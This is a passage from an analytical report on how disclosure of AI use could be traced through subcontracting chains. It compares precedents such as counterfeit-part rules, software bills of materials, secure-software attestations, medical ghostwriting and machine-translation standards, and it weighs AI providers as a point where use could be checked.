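A similar rule would suit subcontracted AI work. Anyone in the chain who can show who or what made a section could rely on that record, and would otherwise have to check the section as if a model had made it. The consultancy could then deal with the soil section honestly either by getting the analyst's account of the work or by having someone compare a sample from each drilling crew with the original logs. The rule doesn't depend on the analyst telling the truth about everything, and it requires more checking when the origin of the work is unknown, which a statement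 beginning "to our knowledge" doesn't.

Replacing suspect memory chips in one missile system's computers had cost taxpayers nearly $2.7 million. Section 818 also barred contractors, at first, from billing the government for such work. Later amendments allowed it in limited circumstances, on conditions that include prompt reporting, so contractors now have a financial reason to report counterfeits they find. The lower charge suggested earlier for suppliers who promptly correct a false "no AI" statement would work the same way.

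Nobody can say how far the rules reduced counterfeiting. In a 2016 review, the GAO counted 526 suspect parts reported to the shared database over five years, mostly by contractors, and warned that many others had probably gone unreported. The criminal penalty has been enforced, however. Peter Picone, a Massachusetts dealer who imported counterfeit chips and sold some for use on Navy submarines, was sentenced to 37 months in prison in 2015.

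### Lists of software components

Most programs contain a lot of code that their makers took from elsewhere. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists these components, typically with each one's supplier, name, version and dependencies. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, a firm with good SBOMs can search them to find which products contain it. In December 2021, a serious flaw was discovered in Log4j, a free component that programs use to record their activity. Many firms lacked good SBOMs, and some spent weeks working out where they had used Log4j.

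The duty to list components passes down the supply chain fairly easily, because much of the information comes with the code. A program can read the files that list a project's components, or scan the finished product for known code. A buyer with its own scanner can therefore check part of a supplier's list without the supplier's help.

Software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list a program's components, can be inaccurate. In *On the Correctness of Metadata-Based SBOM Generation* (2024), Yu and colleagues ran four popular tools on 7,876 open-source projects and found large differences between the lists they produced for the same code. Balliu and colleagues (2023) compared six tools on complex Java projects and also found conflicting results. One reason is that projects can declare components in many ways, and each tool can read only some of them. Code that a programmer pastes in by hand,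 as AI-written code usually is, may not appear at all because no file lists it.

### The secure-development attestation

Alongside the lists, the American government tried signed attestations. In a 2022 memorandum, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, told them to use only software whose producer attested that it followed certain secure practices. According to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026), a second memorandum clarified that the producer of the finished product had to attest. A standard form followed in March 2024. If a producer couldn't sign, the agency had to ask OMB for more time to keep using the software.

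Putting the duty on one company avoids the problem of contracting with strangers further down the chain. The producer must either find out what it needs to know or accept the risk of signing without knowing. One item on the form covered keeping records, as far as feasible, of where code came from, including components from other firms. But no item covered AI, and the producer didn't have to attach evidence, which a system built on in-toto or SLSA would require.

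The general requirement ended less than two years after the form appeared. OMB withdrew both memoranda on 23 January 2026 in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). It called the processes they had imposed "unproven and burdensome" and said those processes put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs, and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form and write contracts that let them ask for a current SBOM.

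The memorandum gives no figures for either the burden or the benefit. Steve Lipner, who heads the industry group SAFECode, disagreed about the burden, writing in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the group hadn't found the attestation especially burdensome, because a company with a mature security programme would already be producing the evidence. SAFECode's main complaint had been that the form covered only some of the recommended practices.

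Both could be right. If a form costs a well-run company little to sign, the buyer may also learn little from it, because a badly run company can sign the same form. An "AI used: yes/no" box on every federal contract could achieve as little unless somebody reads the answers and acts on them.

False statements about software security can still be expensive. In 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security weaknesses and misrepresented how well they met security standards. The settlement included no finding of liability, and the case didn't depend on the attestation form.

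### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials lists what an AI system contains or depends on, such as its models and training data, so it wouldn't necessarily show the council whether AI helped produce the work. If the specialist firm sold a program that sends borehole logs to Claude for classification, the program's AI bill of materials should name Claude. But the analyst's script runs without a model, so its AI bill of materials would list none, even though a model wrote the script. A supplier could correctly provide an empty AI bill of materials for a product written entirely by AI.

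Disclosures about AI models themselves are also incomplete. In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) examined what the makers of 26 code-writing models disclose about matters such as data sources, labour and energy use. The models scored an average of 1.77 out of 5 when judged only on their model cards, the summary pages published with them. The average rose to 2.82 when Xu and colleagues followed the links on those pages to papers and other documents.

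Much of the missing information was therefore published elsewhere. One tool for generating AI bills of materials identified the technical paper for the model OLMo 2 7B but still reported the model's energy use as missing, although the paper gives it as 131 megawatt-hours. Following links introduced a new kind of error because some led to documents about a different model or version. A client that collects AI disclosures from suppliers' emails, forms and cover letters should expect both problems.

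Xu and colleagues also cite a study of 232,270 chains running from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one item had no declared licence. Declaring a licence is free, takes one line and embarrasses nobody, so disclosures of AI use are unlikely to be passed down such chains more reliably.

### Ghostwriters in medical journals

The drug-trial example, in which a freelance writer drafts an article and three doctors sign it, follows a pattern much older than language models. A drug company would hire a medical communications agency to plan a set of articles. The agency's writers prepared outlines and drafts, the company commented on them, and someone then recruited an academic to sign as the author. The journal and its readers saw only the academic's name, and perhaps a line thanking someone for "editorial assistance".

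Readers couldn't have discovered this from the articles. The evidence came from internal company files that courts obtained when patients sued over harm they blamed on drugs. Ross and colleagues (2008) used such files to study articles about Merck's painkiller Vioxx. Of 72 review articles, only half disclosed Merck's sponsorship or a payment to the author. About 1,500 other documents, which a court released in 2009, showed how the agency DesignWrite had produced articles on hormone therapy for the drug company Wyeth. According to Fugh-Berman (2010), DesignWrite charged $25,000 for an article reporting a trial.

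Medical journals mostly follow the authorship rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. These require an author to have contributed substantially to the work, helped draft or revise the article, approved the final version and accepted responsibility for it. Anyone else who helped with the writing should be named in the acknowledgements, along with whoever paid them. Since 2023 the committee has also asked authors to disclose any use of AI tools. Every article has to pass through a journal, so editors can ask for disclosure there, but they can only ask the authors and have no right to inspect a writing agency's files.

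Ghost authorship seems to have become less common. Wislar and colleagues (2011) surveyed researchers who had published in six leading journals and estimated that 7.9% of articles published in 2008 had a ghost author, meaning someone who deserved to be named as an author and wasn't. A similar survey had put the figure at 11.5% in 1996. Respondents were reporting on their own articles, though, and stricter rules may have made some of them less willing to admit to ghost authorship.

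Ghost authorship appeared much more common when researchers checked records than when they asked people about it. Gøtzsche and colleagues (2007) compared the original plans for 44 industry-run trials from the mid-1990s with the published articles, and found signs of ghost authorship in 75% of the trials. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because these trials were older and all came from industry, and most of the uncredited contributors were statisticians who had planned the analysis. Still, the gap resembles the one between the AI use Prolific workers reported and the use shown in their chat histories.

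The most useful change may have been that medical writing became respectable. Papers reporting trials now commonly name a medical writer in the acknowledgements, and a company loses little by naming one. This removed much of the reason to hide honest help, but it didn't stop companies that wanted an independent-looking name on a marketing article. People who lent their names were rarely penalized. Wyeth's owner, Pfizer, paid large sums to women who had taken Wyeth's hormones, but the payments were for harm the women blamed on the drugs, and the ghostwriting served as evidence.

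### Human and machine translation

Translation agencies have had to distinguish human work from edited machine output for years, and they have used two separate standards to do it. ISO 17100 (2015) covers human translation. It requires a qualified translator to translate and check the text, and then a second person to compare it with the original. It explicitly excludes edited machine output. ISO 18587 (2017) covers the editing of machine output, called post-editing, and sets out what an editor must do to bring that output up to the quality of a human translation.

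The chain in translation work is usually short. A client hires an agency, which hires a freelance translator and perhaps a freelance reviser. Under ISO 17100, the agency remains responsible for work it passes to others, and an auditor who certifies the agency can examine a sample of its project files. The files may show who translated and revised a contract, but they won't show whether the translator started from a machine's draft.

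Both the agency and the freelancer can gain by passing off post-edited machine translation as human translation. If an agency charges 12p a word for human translation and 6p for post-editing, it gains £600 on a 10,000-word manual by selling post-editing as human translation. If the agency is honest and pays the freelancer the full human rate, the freelancer can post-edit instead and keep the difference. Translators have long complained about such practices, but there don't seem to be good figures on how common they are. Without a reliable way to tell the two products apart, a survey would again have to rely on people admitting to them.

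Part of the difficulty lies in the texts themselves. In *Post-editese*, Toral (2019) found that edited machine translations had, on average, a simpler vocabulary than human translations and stayed closer to the original. But Daems, De Clercq and Macken (2017) found that neither people nor a trained classifier could reliably sort individual texts into the two groups. A difference that shows up across many texts may not help classify a single manual, as one would expect from Chakraborty and colleagues' work on detectors.

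Translation standards treat machine-assisted translation as a separate product with its own name, method and price, while most AI clauses don't do this for AI-assisted work. A client can order machine-assisted translation for an internal manual and pay for human translation of a contract. An engineering client could similarly ask for two quotes, one for soil classification by an engineer and one for classification by a model with an engineer checking every borehole. The analyst could then sell the model-assisted version openly, at a price between £900 and £2,400.

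### How the precedents compare

| What suppliers had to disclose | Could a test on the finished product check it? | Was there a narrow point to audit? | Did anyone pay for false statements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of minerals | Partly for gold, by comparing it with samples from known mines | Yes, the smelters | Little enforcement |
| Origin of electronic parts | Yes, in a laboratory | Partly, the manufacturers and their authorised dealers | Yes, including prison sentences |
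| Software components | Partly, by scanning the program | Partly, the maker of the finished product | No well-known case about the lists themselves |
| Secure software development | Only indirectly, by looking for flaws | The maker of the finished product | Settlements over security claims, but not over the form |
| Medical ghostwriters | No | Journals, which could ask but not inspect | Rarely |
| Machine translation | Not reliably for a single text | Certified agencies, but not freelancers' homes | Little public record |
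| AI use | Not reliably once people have edited the work | Perhaps the large AI providers | Mostly for the resulting errors or false claims about hours and checking |

The rules for electronic parts come closest to meeting all three conditions, but contractors still went months without reporting counterfeits, and nobody knows how many remain. The conflict minerals rules had the best point in the supply chain for checks, but the tests were weak and enforcement was weaker. Most companies that investigated couldn't trace their metal.

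There is clearly no comparable test for AI use. A sanded chip still has its scratches after seven sales, but each edit to an AI-written paragraph removes some of the evidence that AI wrote it. Ordinary contract and fraud law provide penalties, but these seldom apply to nondisclosure itself. The remaining question is whether AI use could be checked at some point in the chain.

### AI providers as a checking point

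A few companies run the most widely used models, much as a few smelters process most of the world's tin. Each provider knows which account used which model and when, and may also keep the prompts and replies for a while. No firm above the analyst in the embankment chain has any of this information.

The AI provider could issue a receipt for each session. The analyst would enter the council's contract number at the start, and the provider would send the council a short, signed record of the model and date without relying on the three handovers. But an analyst who wants to hide the session can leave out the number.

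A lookup service wouldn't need the analyst's help. The provider would store what its models wrote, and a client could submit a passage to check for close matches. Krishna and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with 15 million stored texts. Searching by meaning found 80% to 97% of texts that another program had paraphrased, while wrongly matching 1% of human-written texts. Commercial providers would have to search far more texts, which would probably make false matches more common.

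Suppose five providers produce 90% of the AI text in suppliers' work, and each can recognise 80% of its own text after editing. Together they would find 72% of the AI-written deliverables, compared with 40% for the detector in the earlier example. But if each provider also wrongly matched 1% of human deliverables, about 4.9% of human deliverables would match at least one provider's store. Among 1,000 deliverables, 300 of them AI-written, the client would get about 216 correct matches and 34 false ones.

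The service would also create a serious privacy problem. Providers would have to keep text they now delete within weeks, and a rival could submit guesses about a confidential report to see which ones matched. Allowing only a court or an independent reviewer to run lookups would reduce that risk, but would make the service too slow for routine checks when work is delivered.

Providers don't always know who their users are. If the analyst used a model through an office program, the model's provider might know only the name of the company that makes the program. That company would then have to keep records too.

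The biggest difference from smelting is that people can avoid the providers. Ore has to be smelted before anyone can use it, but an analyst can download an open model and run it on a laptop. If providers began answering clients' questions, people who wanted to hide their AI use would have a good reason to switch to open models, so finding no match at any provider would not prove that a person had done the work. A lookup would be more useful when someone forgot to reply or an email was lost, which probably accounts for a good share of the missing answers.

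In the earlier example, a model version confused two units of soil strength. The provider could use account records to warn everyone who had used that version, without storing any text, much as carmakers write to registered owners about a recall. The embankment analyst would get an email in November naming the model and the dates, and could check the March calculations the same day. The council would hear about it only if the analyst told the specialist firm, the firm told the consultancy, and the consultancy told the council.
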